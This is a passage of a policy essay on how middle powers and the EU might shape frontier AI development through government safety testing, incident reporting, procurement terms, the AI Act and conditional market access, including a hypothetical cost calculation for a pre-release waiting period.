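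Russia told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. This is closer to the American position than to the French one. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and wanted governments to write common rules through the UN.

Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, thinks that middle powers should build their own institutions and deal directly with Silicon Valley. The Paris Declaration is an example of such direct dealing, and three large American companies signed it although their government would not. But Anthropic obeyed the June ban on foreign users, which showed that such a company follows Washington's orders in a dispute. Middle powers can therefore ask it only for things that Washington does not oppose.

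### Testing, incident reports and public purchasing

There is decent evidence that government testing improves the safety of individual products. In September 2025, OpenAI described how British government testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. The company fixed problems and retrained some of its filters in response. A middle power can do this useful work without threatening anyone, but the testing did not slow the development of OpenAI's next product.

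Testers' access depends on companies' goodwill, and companies do not always keep their promises in the way governments expect. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be transparent about how they tested frontier models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, short safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. The Paris Declaration lists the Seoul commitments among its foundations.

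Incident reports could have a larger effect over time. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed in Paris, and the public learned of July's break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it. With a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting, governments would hear about such events even if the company preferred to keep quiet, and could see whether they were becoming more frequent. A series of serious incidents might do more to persuade a reluctant government than another declaration. However, the Paris signatories have only agreed to explore whether a reporting mechanism would help.

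Governments could also refuse to buy a model unless its developer had given their institutes access before release. They could usually do this through purchasing rules rather than a new law. A single ministry has little influence over a company with customers worldwide, but if all 24 countries used the same contract terms, a developer would find it easier to meet them once than to lose all those contracts. The terms would cover only the models that governments wanted to buy.

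### Access to the European market

The strongest measure short of restricting supply is to keep a company's products out of a large market. Italy tried this in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned after about four weeks with more privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. A single country had changed a leading company's product, but the changes it asked for were easy to make, and OpenAI kept working on new models throughout.

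The EU's AI Act applies the same principle on a much larger scale. It entered into force in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act, the Commission's power to fine these developers was scheduled to begin in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

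Unlike the declarations, the Act is binding and has an enforcer. But its threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and crossing it leads to extra duties rather than a ban.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, developers commit to giving the Commission a report on each of their riskiest models and to reporting serious incidents within set deadlines. Google accepted more in the European code than it would have under the Paris Declaration.

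The Act's effect on what these companies do is harder to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Act's duties applied, and in September 2025 California passed its own law requiring such frameworks. The Act probably made some of these practices more uniform and harder to abandon. Developers have kept training more capable models, with no visible pause attributable to European rules.

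Companies have also used access to their products to put pressure on Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new version of its Llama model that could handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. European companies had asked for a delay too, so American pressure was not the only reason. But the episode suggests the EU was more worried about missing out on AI than the developers were about losing European customers.

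A hypothetical example shows how much leverage the EU and its partners might have if they made market access conditional on a waiting period for new models. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in the coalition's countries, so that exclusion would cost it $5 billion a year. Suppose also that it releases two models a year, that a 60-day wait sets its research back by 20 days each time, and that each day of that setback costs it $50 million. Complying would then cost it $2 billion a year, which is less than it would lose by being excluded.

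The result changes if the delay lets a rival catch up. Losing a quarter of its business outside the coalition would cost the developer another $3.75 billion, and it would then do better to give up the coalition's customers. The threat therefore works best when every serious competitor also sells in the coalition's countries. Chinese developers and American companies that sell mainly at home could ignore it. Washington could also retaliate against the coalition. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies.

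The effect of an EU rule depends as much on its wording as on the size of the European market. If the EU required a 60-day wait before release in Europe, a developer could still release the model elsewhere immediately. To slow research, the EU would have to bar from its market any developer that had used its newest model to build a successor too soon, even if the developer never sold the newest model in Europe. The AI Act does not do this. It mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may never reach the market. A European rule on such internal use would face the same obstacle as PauseAI's plan, because the US government could keep inspectors out.
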